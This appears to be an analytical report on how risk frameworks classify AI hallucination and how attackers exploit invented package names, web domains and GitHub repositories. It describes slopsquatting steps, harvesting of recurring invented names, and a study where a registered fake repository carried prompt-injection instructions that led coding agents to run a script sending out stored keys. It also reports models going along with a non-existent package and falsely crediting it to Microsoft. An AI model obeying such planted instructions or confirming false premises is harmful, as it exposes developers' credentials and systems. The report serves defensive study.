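| The hospital releases a chatbot that is unreliable on drug questions | Human | Unintentional | Pre-deployment | 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness |
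| In another version, an attacker has altered the drug leaflets that the chatbot consults | Human | Intentional | Post-deployment | 2.2 AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks |

The first three classifications are all defensible, and each suggests a different remedy. The hospital could improve the answers, warn patients to check them, or test the chatbot properly before releasing it. If an analyst has to choose a single row, that choice makes one remedy seem most relevant, perhaps without the analyst noticing.

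The causal labels are also too broad to identify a technical cause. If the chatbot had correctly repeated an outdated leaflet, the analyst could still label the answer "AI", "unintentional" and "post-deployment", although the remedy would be different.

The package case works better as two entries than as one. The assistant's recommendation is caused by AI, unintentional and post-deployment, and belongs in 3.1. The malicious package is caused by a human, intentional and post-deployment. It fits 2.2 fairly well, since the MIT AI Risk Initiative includes weaknesses in software development toolchains there. NIST's Information Security is a weaker match because it does not mention development tools.

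### How industry frameworks file the same error

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry association for cloud security, wrote its *CSA Large Language Model (LLM) Threats Taxonomy* (2024) to give practitioners a common vocabulary. It describes the taxonomy's subject as risk scenarios and threats to large language models. False output is slightly awkward to classify under that description because a false answer threatens the person who reads it, not the model.

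The closest category in the threats taxonomy is "Model Failure/Malfunctioning". HITRUST, an organisation that certifies companies' information security, matches its own entry on confabulation to this category. *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs*, the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA)'s advice on OWASP's 2025 list, gives the match some support. Its section on misinformation recommends testing models against hallucination benchmarks and refers readers to the taxonomy for more. This shows that the CSA considers the taxonomy relevant to hallucination, but not which category applies.

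IBM's placement is clearer. *AI Risk Atlas* (2025), which describes IBM's catalogue, classifies hallucination as an output risk under the dimension of robustness. IBM explains on its website that the categories reflect where a risk originates. This can mislead readers about hallucination, because Kalai and colleagues trace it to pretraining and to tests that reward guessing, both of which come before the output in which the error becomes visible. Readers might also look for hallucination under accuracy, another of IBM's dimensions.

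The atlas website lists four categories: input, inference, output and non-technical risks. The paper lists five, including an agentic category with its own robustness dimension, which contains four risks. A company that uses agents should therefore read the agentic category as well as the entry on hallucination.

IBM defines hallucination as content that is inaccurate or untruthful "with respect to the model's training data or input". Read literally, this definition excludes some false answers. If a shop's chatbot looks up an old policy page and accurately repeats its 30-day limit, the answer is false but agrees with the input. NIST's definition would include it if the chatbot stated it confidently. IBM's definition may be better for a company that wants to know whether a model uses its documents faithfully, but it makes no difference to the customer whether the chatbot or the policy page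 was wrong.

IBM also describes more explicitly than NIST how false output can spread. It warns that people may incorporate a falsehood into later documents or products, and that false output can harm both the users and the owners of a model. For example, someone might copy an invented sales figure from a chatbot's answer into a spreadsheet, and then into a report to investors, who would have no sign that a model had produced it.

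Databricks, which sells a data and AI platform, groups the risks in its AI Security Framework by the system component in which they arise. HITRUST matches confabulation to risk 9.8, "LLM hallucinations", in the September 2024 version. The framework lists this risk under "Model serving – Inference requests", the stage at which a finished model receives and answers questions. This placement would help an engineer decide where to check output, but it would be less useful for determining whether an error began in the training data, because every answer passes through this stage, whatever the cause of its errors.

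HITRUST's definition closely follows NIST's, but says that developers as well as users may be misled. This small change is useful because HITRUST files "hallucinated package squatting", its name for slopsquatting, under confabulation. Unlike NIST's profile, HITRUST also classifies inaccurate output as an integrity issue, which brings false output within the traditional scope of security even when no attacker is involved.

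HITRUST prefers the term "confabulation" because it considers confabulation almost always undesirable, but hallucination often a useful feature of systems whose output varies by chance. A novelist, for example, might want invention from the same model that a pharmacist needs to be accurate. HITRUST cites a NIST footnote for this distinction, but the footnote does not draw it, and NIST's profile treats "hallucinations" as a colloquial name for confabulations. A better citation would have been NIST's observation elsewhere that invention can be desirable in images, audio and video.

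The other entries that HITRUST matches to confabulation show how widely its classification varies. The matching entry in a 2021 report by the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity is "Failure or malfunction of ML application", where ML stands for machine learning. The matches in the US Department of Homeland Security's 2024 guidelines for critical infrastructure are "Brittleness" and "Inadvertent Systemic and Design Flaws". The match in guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, a government intelligence and security agency, is "Generative AI hallucinations", and the match in OWASP's October 2023 list is "Overreliance".

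Some of these matched entries overlap only slightly. A machine learning application can malfunction without stating anything false, for instance by crashing, and a person can rely too heavily on an answer that happens to be true. A company that has dealt with one of these categories cannot assume that it has dealt with the others.

### What a reader of one catalogue misses

The table compares the catalogues using the five questions. For the CSA and Databricks, the category's name and position answer only the first.

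| Catalogue | What caused the falsehood? | Does anyone exploit it? | What kind of content is false? | Who or what relies on it? | What harm results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST profile | The model's statistical prediction | Covered by separate risks | Erroneous statements, departures from the input, contradictions, invented reasoning and citations | Users | Wrong decisions, such as a mistaken diagnosis, and further spread |
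| MIT AI Risk Initiative | AI or human action, with intent and timing, but no technical cause | Shown by the intent label and separate subdomains | Incorrect or deceptive information | Users and others who hold false beliefs | Physical, emotional or material harm, and loss of autonomy |
| Cloud Security Alliance | A failure or malfunction of the model | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
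| IBM | A departure from training data or input | Not part of the definition | Inaccurate or untruthful content | Users, and people who reuse the output | Harm to users and owners, and further misinformation |
| Databricks | Something that arises when the model answers requests | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| HITRUST | Generative AI, with no narrower cause | Yes, through invented package names | Incorrect content, including package names | Users and developers | Loss of integrity, with effects that depend on context |

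Using a single catalogue can produce a misleading count. Suppose a shop reviews ten wrong answers about refunds and finds that the model guessed in four cases and accurately repeated an outdated policy page in six. The shop would report four hallucinations under IBM's definition but could report ten confabulations under NIST's. A manager who saw only the count of four might buy a better model and still have six of the ten errors.

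The choice of catalogue can also determine who handles an incident. An incident classed as a "malfunction" may go to the engineers who maintain the model, and one classed as an "integrity issue" may go to the security team. One classed as "overreliance" may lead to staff training. Any of these responses may be reasonable for the refund error, but if only the engineers respond to the package theft, the attacker could still have working passwords.

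The package attack is also easy to miss. IBM's definition covers the fact that false output can mislead people and spread, but not that an outsider may be waiting for someone to act on it. HITRUST names the attack, but in an entry called confabulation, which the employees who vet software suppliers may never open. OWASP's 2026 list reportedly describes the same attack under Supply Chain.

The NIST and HITRUST definitions also leave a gap for programs that act on output by themselves, because both refer to people who may be misled. If a coding assistant invents a package name and installs the package without asking anyone, the damage can occur before any person has read the name. A team that used either definition to decide which incidents to record could leave this one out.

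## How do attackers exploit invented package names?

### Package registries and slopsquatting

Most programs reuse code other people wrote. Programmers share this code as packages on a registry, a public service that stores each package under a unique name. Python's main registry is the Python Package Index (PyPI), and JavaScript's is npm. To add a Python package, a developer types "pip install" and the package's name. The package's code can then run on her machine, usually with the same access she has.

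*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports about 857,000 registered names on PyPI and 4.2 million on npm. Anyone with an email address can upload a package to either registry for free, and neither reviews a newcomer's first upload. The first person to register an unclaimed name generally decides what its install command installs.

Attackers were abusing package names before developers began asking language models for code. A typosquatter registers a name one or two letters away from a popular package's name and waits for someone to mistype the popular name. In dependency confusion, which the security researcher Alex Birsan disclosed in 2021, an attacker learns the name of a company's internal package and publishes a different package under that name on a public registry. The company's tools may then fetch the public package instead.

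Slopsquatting works the same way, except that a language model produces the wrong name. *Slop* is slang for low-quality AI output. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with coining "slopsquatting" and Andrew Nesbitt, who writes about package registries, with popularizing it.

### Two linked techniques in MITRE ATLAS

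MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) lists the attacker's two preparatory steps as separate techniques. In Discover LLM Hallucinations (AML.T0062), the attacker asks language models for packages, commands, web addresses, organisation names or email addresses, and identifies those that don't exist. In Publish Hallucinated Entities (AML.T0060), the attacker creates one of these missing entities, for example by registering the package or web domain, and waits for a victim to use it.

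MITRE created both techniques in March 2025 and lists them as applying to generative and agentic AI. It rates their maturity as "Demonstrated", and uses "Realized" for techniques such as phishing, which criminals use routinely. Some technique entries link to an equivalent in the more general MITRE ATT&CK, but these two don't, so a team that works only from ATT&CK could miss them.

According to the entry for AML.T0062 (discovery), the names an attacker discovers become possible targets for AML.T0060 (publication). Discovery does no harm by itself, and researchers do it routinely. An attacker needs a name to publish a package under, but can find one without questioning a model, for instance in a research paper or in a developer's complaint that an installation failed. Blocking suspicious prompts would therefore not reliably prevent the attack.

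Such prompts would also be hard to recognise, because they look like ordinary programming questions. They go to the company that runs the model, so the eventual victim never sees them and can't notice anything until the package name appears in an answer.

This makes MITRE's label for the goal of AML.T0062 slightly confusing. The case study below lists the technique under Discovery, which MITRE describes mostly as exploring a victim's systems after breaking in, but a slopsquatter can finish this step before choosing a victim.

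MITRE also runs D3FEND, a catalogue of defensive techniques that links attacks to defences through the files, accounts and other "artifacts" that both act on. The D3FEND pages for the two techniques, *Discover LLM Hallucinations* and *Publish Hallucinated Entities*, list no artifacts yet, so an analyst who follows the links from ATLAS to D3FEND will find no suggested defence against either.

### An empty package with 30,000 downloads

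MITRE illustrates the attack with a case study, *ChatGPT Package Hallucination* (AML.CS0022), which it dates to June 2024 and credits to researchers at the security companies Vulcan Cyber and Lasso Security. The researchers asked ChatGPT how to upload a model to Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The answer included an instruction to install a package called huggingface-cli.

No such package existed on PyPI. Hugging Face's command-line interface (CLI) was part of a package called huggingface_hub. The invented name described a real tool accurately, so even a developer who knew of the tool might not have questioned it.

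The case study has six steps, and MITRE assigns a technique and a goal to each.

| Step | Technique | Goal | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AML.T0040 | AI Model Access | The researchers queried ChatGPT through its public programming interface |
| 2 | AML.T0062 | Discovery | They asked for packages and found suggestions that did not exist |
| 3 | AML.T0060 | Resource Development | They uploaded an empty package to PyPI under an invented name |
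| 4 | AML.T0010.001 | Initial Access | They counted over 30,000 downloads of huggingface-cli |
| 5 | AML.T0011.001 | Execution | Hypothetical: a user loads a malicious package, and its code runs |
| 6 | AML.T0048.003 | Impact | Hypothetical: the code harms the user or an organisation |

MITRE classifies the case as an exercise rather than an incident, which is right because the package was empty. It cites an AI Incident Database entry with a more alarming title that mentions "Potential Malware".

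The name attracted 30,000 downloads, and PyPI delivered the file to whoever requested it. An attacker could have put malicious code in that file. A single developer's passwords may be enough to break into a company, so an attacker would need far fewer downloads.

The download count does not show how many people installed the package. Automated systems often rebuild a program from scratch several times a day and may download its packages each time. Security companies and mirror sites also download new packages to scan or copy them. Aikido, a software security company, calls the downloads "authentic" and says they came within three months. The word "authentic" suggests that someone tried to exclude automated traffic, but it's unclear from the word alone how they did so.

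The count also doesn't show that the downloaders got the name from a model. According to Aikido, the Chinese technology company Alibaba had copied the invented install command into the instructions for one of its public projects. A developer who followed those instructions could have downloaded the package without using ChatGPT. Others may have guessed the name, which is an obvious one for the tool.

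The researchers could roughly estimate the background traffic by uploading another empty package under a random name that no model suggests and counting its downloads. Tracing the remaining downloads to a model would be harder, because an install command looks the same whether the developer copied it from a chatbot or a web page.

### The first large measurement

The case study shows that the attack can work for one name. *We Have a Package for You!*, by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, measures how many invented package names models produce. The study first appeared in June 2024 and won a Distinguished Paper Award at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2025.

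Researchers tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024 on two sets of programming questions. One set came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and a language model wrote the other. The models produced 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code.

The researchers counted a package name as invented if it was missing from their lists of names on PyPI and npm. This method misses any invented name that somebody has already registered, so the true rate could be higher. An attacker who registers an invented name would therefore lower the measured rate.

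Spracklen and colleagues found that the average rate of invented packages was at least 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source models. Socket, a company that checks packages for malicious code, puts the overall rate at 19.7%, which is close to the open-source average and mostly describes those models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. CodeLlama 7B and CodeLlama 34B had the highest, both more than a third.

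The models invented 205,474 different names. That is an alarming measure of their unreliability, but it overstates how many names are useful to attackers. According to Churilov, 81% of the names in the study came from one of the 16 models, and a name that appears once in half a million samples is unlikely to bring an attacker a victim.

### Why repetition matters more than the average rate

An attacker has to choose a name before the victim asks a question. The number of installations that one registered name can expect is roughly

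installations = Q × p × f.

Here Q is the number of package suggestions that models give developers, p is the share of those suggestions that contain this name, and f is the share of suggestions containing this name that end in an installation. A published hallucination rate is the sum of p over all invented names, but an attacker gains only from the names they register.

Suppose two models each make a million package suggestions. The first invents 20% of them but never repeats an invented name, so an attacker who registers one of those names catches a single suggestion. The second invents only 1%, but a tenth of those are the same name, so registering it catches 1,000. The second model is much more useful to an attacker, even though the first is much worse for developers who want working code.

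Spracklen and colleagues reran the same prompts to test whether models would repeat invented package names. TechRadar's *"Slopsquatting" attacks are using AI-hallucinated names resembling popular libraries to spread malware* reports that 58% of the invented names recurred more than once in ten runs. Nesbitt's *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025) says that 43% appeared consistently, probably by a stricter standard for repetition. Either way, an attacker who collected invented names from a model's answers would have a good chance of seeing many of them again.

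This test still favors the attacker, because real developers rarely type the exact question that the attacker used. It is more useful to know which names recur across different questions and models. Churilov provides that evidence by rerunning the Spracklen study's prompts on five newer models. Each model answered each prompt only once, so any name that recurred within a model did so across different prompts.

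The five models invented 2,282 distinct package names, including 104 that all five invented. By Churilov's counts, these 104 make up less than 5% of the distinct names but about 42% of all the times a model mentioned an invented package. They appeared about 26 times each on average, while the other names averaged fewer than two appearances. An attacker could target only these 104 names and cover a large share of the errors.

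He suggests two reasons why different companies' models invent the same name. Their training data may include the same tutorials that use a package's informal name instead of its registered one. The models may also extend a real naming pattern too far. In either case, if one company fixed its model, the others' models would still give the name in their answers.

Attackers can't use some of the 104 names. Four are in a part of npm that belongs to the Ember software project, where outsiders can't publish. PyPI also prohibits certain names. Its security team reviewed an earlier version of Churilov's list, with more than 100 PyPI names, and found that outsiders could register 41 of them, which is still plenty because one good name can be enough for an attack.

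Finding the names is cheap. Churilov estimates that his queries cost about $1,160. *PackMonitor* (2026) points out that attackers no longer have to guess which names will deceive people, because they can collect the ones that popular models often generate. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) describes HFUZZER, a research tool that automatically generates varied coding tasks and triggered more distinct invented names than an earlier method. It was built for testing, but an attacker could use the same approach for AML.T0062.

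### What has changed in newer models

Churilov tested models released between October 2025 and March 2026. He collected the answers in April 2026 and, in November, checked the names against the live registries rather than a stored list. A name counted as invented only if no package had that name when the model answered.

| Model | Invented share of package mentions |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% |
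| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% |

The clearest change is in open models, whose trained parameters are public. In the 2024 study, they invented package names about four times as often as commercial models did. The rate for one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, now falls within the same narrow range as the commercial models' rates.

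The lowest rate of invented package names has barely changed. Claude Haiku 4.5's 3.63% is practically the same as GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59%, although models have become much better at programming since then. One possible explanation is that package names are arbitrary facts that a model has to remember, so better programming skill doesn't supply them.

Churilov also reports that the earlier study found more invented names in JavaScript, while all five newer models produce more in Python. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, had a rate of 5.13% for Python and 1.67% for JavaScript.

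Hallucination rates from different studies are hard to compare because small decisions about counting have large effects. Python code often imports a package under a different name from the one on the registry. Developers install opencv-python, for instance, but write "import cv2". A researcher who treats every imported name as a package name can mistake correct code for a hallucination. Churilov made this mistake in earlier versions of his paper, and correcting it along with several smaller ones lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

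He did not apply the same corrections to the 2024 results. If those contain similar errors, the older models' true rates were lower than published, and the newer models have improved even less. It may be fairer to compare his uncorrected figures, which ranged from 4.62% to 6.10%, with the 2024 average of 5.2% for commercial models, and that comparison shows no sign of improvement.

Smaller models remain much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, including some small enough to run on a laptop, and found that an average of 24.7% of the Python packages they named were invented. The smallest Qwen model invented nearly half of the packages it named. Counting Python's standard library modules, which need no installation, as missing packages would have wrongly raised the average to 32.3%.

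Churilov's figures therefore may not apply to a company that runs a small model on its own computers. His range may be too low even for the models he tested, because the prompts have been public since January 2025 and may have been in the models' training data. Questions written by a language model also produced more invented names than questions from Stack Overflow, which suggests that the rate depends on how familiar a question is. Systems that look up packages before answering could do better, but he did not test them.

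These studies mostly measure names that a model introduces by itself. A developer can also bring an invented name to the model, perhaps from a colleague's message or another chatbot. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) describes a test in which the user asks for help with an npm package that does not exist. Of 17 models, 16 went along with the request. DeepSeek V3.2 supplied an install command, a usage example, configuration options and a security tip.

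In a second example, MiniMax-M3, the model with the lowest hallucination rate in that study, attributed a non-existent package to Microsoft. The package was supposed to remove hostile code from text that users submit, so a malicious version would have been part of the program's own defenses. The false attribution adds to the risk because developers often check no further when they see a well-known publisher. A model that rarely invents package names may still fail to correct a false one it is given, so asking a second chatbot whether a package is real is a poor substitute for looking it up.

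### Reducing the number of invented names

Spracklen and colleagues also tried several ways to reduce package hallucinations, and report that these significantly reduced the number of invented packages while maintaining code quality. Code quality matters here because a method could otherwise score well by making a model avoid packages or write worse programs.

*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* compares methods that leave the model's training unchanged. The results for Python vary widely.

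| Method | How it works | Invented packages |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | The model answers normally | 24.7% |
| Greedy decoding | The model always chooses the most likely next piece of text | 19.3% |
| Self-refinement | The model reviews and revises its own answer | 19.0% |
| Retrieval | The model receives relevant information with the question | 11.5% |
| DoLa | The method compares predictions from different layers of the model | 32.3% |

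Retrieval more than halved the rate, but about one package in nine was still invented. Retrieval also requires maintaining a source of package information and searching it for each question. Self-refinement needs no outside source, but it takes more computing time because the model must process its answer again. It performed only slightly better than greedy decoding.

DoLa, which was designed to make models more factual, made the problem worse. A security team should therefore test any general remedy for hallucination on package names before relying on it.

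Greedy decoding reduces errors, but it makes the remaining ones easier for an attacker to predict, a drawback that the table does not show. It removes the random variation between answers, so a model that still invents a package name for a given question will tend to invent the same one every time.

Other methods rely on a registry to determine which names are real. *PackMonitor* proposes monitoring names as the model generates them, aiming to eliminate package hallucinations. Churilov describes a newer method by Spracklen and three co-authors that trains a model to stop suggesting names missing from a registry. Both methods suit the period before an attack, when nobody has registered the invented name.

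Like any check that a package exists, both approaches fail once the attacker has registered the name. Spracklen et al. call this "oracle poisoning" because the attacker has corrupted the source the method relies on. In the worst case, training would then teach the model that the attacker's package is a correct answer.

Detecting a suspicious package that exists requires more than an existence check. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) describes a two-layer detector for Python code generated by models that run locally. The first layer checks whether a package is on PyPI. The second is a statistical classifier that uses ten features of the package's name and PyPI record. Half of the packages the detector flagged were already on PyPI as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects, so the first layer alone would have missed them.

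Raj and Sahu use "hallucination" to mean a registered package that is probably not the one the developer needs. Most of the other studies would count such a package as real. Raj and Sahu's result is relevant to security because an installer would fetch these packages without an error message, but a poor-quality lookalike is not necessarily malicious. A team using a detector like theirs would still need to decide what to do with a flagged package, and the safest controls act when someone tries to install it.

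### Is anyone using this attack?

There is strong evidence that the attack could work, but little that criminals deliberately use it. News coverage doesn't always make this difference clear. TechRadar's headline says that slopsquatting attacks "are using" invented names to spread malware, but the article says there were no confirmed cases when it was published.

Churilov reports the closest thing to a confirmed case. Of the 2,282 names that the five models invented in April 2026, 25 had a package by November 7. One of these was on npm, and a public database of malicious packages listed it. The npm registry removed the package and put a placeholder under its name. Somebody published malware under the name after models had invented it, which is the order that slopsquatting requires.

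The publisher may still never have consulted a model. Of the 104 names that all five models invented, 54 differ from a registered package by a single character, so an ordinary typosquatter might choose them too. To confirm slopsquatting, investigators would need evidence of how the publisher chose the name, such as the attacker's prompts or a group of packages that matches one model's errors too closely to be a coincidence.

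The other 24 registrations are weaker evidence. Two of the packages were empty, and the publisher of one described it as a reservation of the name. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the remaining 22, which may be malicious, defensive or ordinary software. He also had no comparison group of equally plausible names that models do not suggest, so it is unclear whether a registration rate of about 1% in six months is unusual.

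On April 30, 2026, he accidentally published his list of names that all five models had invented, which let him test whether publishing such names attracts attackers. The list stayed online for six months. In the main comparison, nobody registered any of the 87 published names, while somebody registered two of 101 similar unpublished ones. This is mildly reassuring, but people downloaded the archived list only 20 times, and the experiment could reliably detect only a very large effect. Attackers can also make their own lists, and we can infer little from the result about how many are doing so.

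Churilov also found at least 23 package names that the models suggest and that once hosted malware. He considers them natural targets for slopsquatting, but an attacker cannot simply re-register 13 of them, all on npm, because placeholders now occupy those names. The earlier malware is also weak evidence of past slopsquatting, because it predates the models' answers in his experiment. A model might have learned a name from code that used the malicious package or from an article warning about it.

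Two other packages often appear in discussions of the threat. One is react-codeshift, an npm package that Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido, registered as a precaution in January 2026. The name combines those of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod, and nobody appears to have planted it. DZone, a website for software developers, reports that the name spread to 237 public code repositories as people copied and modified instructions for AI agents, and that agent tools tried to install it. This is a better demonstration than huggingface-cli in one respect, because the error had already spread into other people's projects, so researchers did not have to elicit it by questioning a chatbot.

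The other package, unused-imports, was certainly malicious. Its publisher wanted to catch developers who confused it with the real package eslint-plugin-unused-imports. DZone reports that the malicious package still received 233 downloads a week in February 2026, after npm had blocked it. It suggests that AI tools may still recommend the name, or that some projects had saved the package as a dependency before npm acted. A person could easily shorten the real name to unused-imports, so a model need not have been involved.

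| Package name | Was the package malicious? | Did a model's invention lead to it? |
|---|---|---|
| huggingface-cli | No, researchers published it empty | Yes, they took the name from ChatGPT |
| react-codeshift | No, a researcher registered it as a precaution | Probably, according to Aikido |
| One npm name in Churilov's data | Yes | Models invented it first, but the publisher's source is unknown |
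| 23 names with earlier malware | Yes, before the registries removed it | Unknown, because the malware predates the test |
| unused-imports | Yes | Unproven |

There may be no clear case partly because one would be hard to recognise. If the developer in the bank-statement example reported the theft, investigators would find a record of her installing a malicious package with an ordinary name. They would learn that the name came from the assistant only if she remembered this or had kept the conversation. Some slopsquatting attacks may therefore already be recorded as typosquatting.

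The registries could provide better evidence. When someone tries to install a package that does not exist, the registry returns a "not found" error. Nesbitt suggests that registries could log these errors to help identify slopsquatting. If a sudden series of requests for the same plausible name failed, and an unknown publisher then released a package under that name, the registry would have good reason to inspect the package before many people installed it.

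## Which other invented references can be exploited?

Models can also invent names for web domains, code repositories and add-ons for AI agents, which a stranger can then register, much as with package names. Two research teams published large tests of these three kinds in the summer of 2026. MITRE's technique for publishing invented entities, AML.T0060, is broad enough to cover all of them.

### Phantom squatting

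Suppose a customer asks a chatbot for her bank's business login page, and it gives her an address that looks right but uses a domain nobody has registered. An attacker can register the domain, put a copy of the bank's login page there, and collect passwords, which is known as phishing. *Phantom Squatting*, a June 2026 study by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gave this version of the attack its name.

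The researchers used an automated agent to write 685,339 prompts about the services of 913 brands. Two small, inexpensive models from 2025 answered them at three temperature settings, which control how random a model's choices are. At the lowest, 0.1, a model nearly always picks the most likely next piece of text, and at the highest, 1.5, it often picks less likely ones.

The answers contained 2.1 million different web addresses. Of these, 809,455 (37%) did not resolve, meaning the Domain Name System, the internet's directory of domains, had no working entry for them. Security databases flagged another 13,229 (0.6%) as malicious.

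Neither figure measures the chance that an ordinary user will get a bad link. The prompts exploited known weaknesses, such as a model's tendency to accept a false premise, and the researchers excluded answers that gave no address. They also counted each different address once, so a real login page that the models gave a thousand times counts as much as an invented address that appeared once. The 13,229 malicious addresses endanger anyone who follows them, but the models may have learned some of them from their training text rather than invented them.

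Unit 42 uses two measures to judge how useful an invented domain would be to an attacker. "Thermal hallucination persistence" is how consistently a model invents the same domain at different temperatures. "Cross-model hallucination consensus" occurs when different models invent the same domain for the same prompt. Unit 42 gives no formula for either measure and doesn't report how many domains score highly.

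Even at the lowest temperature, 35% of the addresses failed to resolve, compared with 33% at the middle setting and 43% at the highest.

The study's count of unregistered domains is also hard to reconcile with its other figures. Unit 42 divides the 809,455 failed addresses into three classes:

- an invented page on a registered domain (49.7%)
- an invented subdomain, which is a prefix such as "billing" that a domain's owner can add (39.5%)
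- an invented domain (10.8%, or about 87,630 addresses)

By these definitions, only the last class contains unregistered domains, so its 87,630 addresses can contain at most 87,630 of them, but the study reports about 250,000. The researchers say they extracted the parent domain from every failed address, but they don't explain why so many parent domains in the other classes were unregistered.

One possible explanation is that the classes describe the form of an address rather than the part the model invented. In one of the study's examples, the models put "admin" and "billing" in front of a domain that nobody had registered. An invented page also can't stop a domain from resolving, because the Domain Name System doesn't look up pages. The study doesn't establish whether this explanation is right, but if it is, the total of 250,000 could be correct and the definitions wrong.

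### Did the models predict the attackers' domains?

The researchers put the unregistered domains on a watchlist and compared it with new registrations. They describe five domains that somebody registered after a model had invented them, and a sixth that an attacker was already using.

| Imitated organisation | Time from invention to registration | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| National postal service | 51 days | A page offering a malicious Android app |
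| Sports betting operator | 45 days | A copied site that stole login details, aimed at Bangladesh |
| Competing betting operator | 40 days | A matching site from the same person or group |
| Regional European bank | 35 days | A new registration of a domain that someone had owned before |
| Postal service's online marketplace | 23 days | A phishing site called Montana Empire |
| Bank in the United Arab Emirates | Registered 11 months before | A site that stole login details from IT staff |

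The study's summary gives lead times of 18 to 51 days, but no case in the study has an 18-day lead time. The missing case may be a domain ending in "benefitsportal", which the study includes in its closing list of suspicious domains but never discusses.

Montana Empire is the best-documented case. On March 8, 2026, the two models produced 13 addresses on the same unregistered domain, some at the lowest temperature. On March 31, someone registered the domain and put up a copy of the marketplace that collected card details and identity data. Files on the server showed that the attacker had built the site with an AI coding assistant. Unit 42 concludes that the attacker, like its own test, got the domain from a model's prediction. But the activity it describes from the assistant's logs includes only copying shop pages and writing code, not choosing a domain.

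The attacker could have thought of the name without help. La Opinión's *Phantom squatting* (2026) lists an older practice called combosquatting, in which criminals add a word to a brand's name. The visible parts of the domains in the table fit this pattern, with endings such as "login", "business" and "empresas", the Spanish word for companies.

High persistence makes the question harder to settle, because a domain that two models give at every temperature is probably also the name a person would guess first. The researchers could separate the two explanations with a second watchlist, made by adding common words to brand names without a model. If criminals registered names from both lists equally often, the models would have added little. The study doesn't include this comparison or report how many of the watched domains people registered for harmless reasons.

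It is also unclear whether any victim reached these sites through a model, because the study reports no visitor records and criminals can send links to the same sites by text message or email. Two of the three prompts it prints for Montana Empire asked for a payment test system and an administrator's dashboard, which shoppers would have little reason to look for. The third, about updating a payment method, is more realistic.

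Some accounts of the study go beyond its evidence. CircleID's *Phantom Squatting* suggests that phantom squatting may be one of the rare attacks that AI causes rather than amplifies. OECD's *AI-Hallucinated Domains Enable New Cyberattacks via Phantom Squatting* (2026), a machine-written entry in an AI incident monitor, lists credential theft as a result. The researchers found sites built to steal credentials, but they did not count victims or trace any to a chatbot's answer.

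The study argues that the models could not have learned the malicious domains in training, because both models came out before anyone registered the domains. This holds for four of the cases. It fails for the Emirati bank, because the imitator registered that domain on April 1, 2025, and one of the models came out in June. That model's training may have ended before April, but the release date doesn't prove that it did. The European bank's domain is doubtful too, because it had an earlier owner and could have appeared in old web pages.

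Unit 42 also stresses that a new domain has no bad reputation, so filters that rely on past reports will miss it. The same is true of most new phishing sites, and Unit 42's *Newly Registered Domains* had already described attackers' preference for new domains as well known.

Palo Alto Networks sells protection against phantom squatting, and the study lists its products. This commercial interest doesn't make the findings wrong, but outsiders would find it hard to repeat the work because the study does not name the models and hides most of the domains. The watchlist may still be useful, because a bank that learns of a likely phishing domain a month early can register it first, whether the attacker would have got the name from a model or thought of it himself.

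### Invented repositories

The evidence for code repositories is stronger in one respect, because researchers watched AI tools fetch the wrong thing. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe an attack they call "adversarial HalluSquatting". The attacker registers a name that models invent and uses prompt injection, putting instructions there for the agent that fetches it.

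GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, identifies each project by its owner and name, but people usually remember only the name. If a developer tells a coding assistant to "clone librepods", which means to copy the project librepods to her machine, the assistant has to supply the owner. The right answer is kavishdevar/librepods, but many models answer librepods/librepods. No account called librepods existed until the researchers registered it.

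The study comprised more than 14,000 runs. In its largest test, six models received 100 requests for each of 15 projects. The models named the wrong owner in 92.4% of answers for ten projects from 2025 that were popular at the time, compared with 0.9% for five famous projects from 2018 or earlier. This is probably because the older projects appeared in the training data and most of the newer ones did not. Sudden popularity helps the attacker because many people then ask for a new project whose owner few models can correctly identify.

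The 92.4% overstates what an attacker could use, because many wrong answers named an account that already belonged to someone else or gave a placeholder such as "username". About 27% of the answers for recent projects named an account that anyone could have registered.

Those names were often easy to guess, because all six models sometimes used the project's name as the owner's name. Spira and colleagues point out that an attacker could register such names for each newly popular project without querying a model. Attackers could also choose the phishing domains without querying a model, but here a model's error sends the victim to the attacker, however the attacker chose the name.

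The researchers then registered librepods/librepods and asked six coding assistants to clone librepods, 20 times in each test. The assistants fetched the wrong repository in 35% to 100% of attempts. The complete attack, in which the assistant also followed the planted instructions, succeeded in 20% to 65% of attempts. In most tests, those instructions led it to run a script that looked like a routine setup check but searched the machine for stored keys, which were fake, and sent them to the researchers.

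The paper's description of the experiment says that the public repository contained this script, but its ethics section says that the team added the script only to copies on its own machine. If the ethics section is right, the test did not show whether GitHub would have caught a malicious upload.

### Searching before fetching

Web search made the largest difference. In one set of tests, the command-line version of the coding tool Cursor gave the right repository 93.4% of the time when it searched first, and 0.9% of the time when it did not. The tool determined when to search, so this wasn't a controlled comparison, but a gap that large is hard to explain by anything other than search.

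How often the assistant searched depended on the model and on small changes in wording. When the user typed "clone" and the project's name, Gemini 3 Flash searched 99% of the time and was wrong 12% of the time. When the user asked it to "print a shell command" for the same job, it searched 2% of the time and was wrong 98% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched more often for the second request than for the first. No wording was safe with every model, so a company can't solve the problem by teaching its developers a better phrase.

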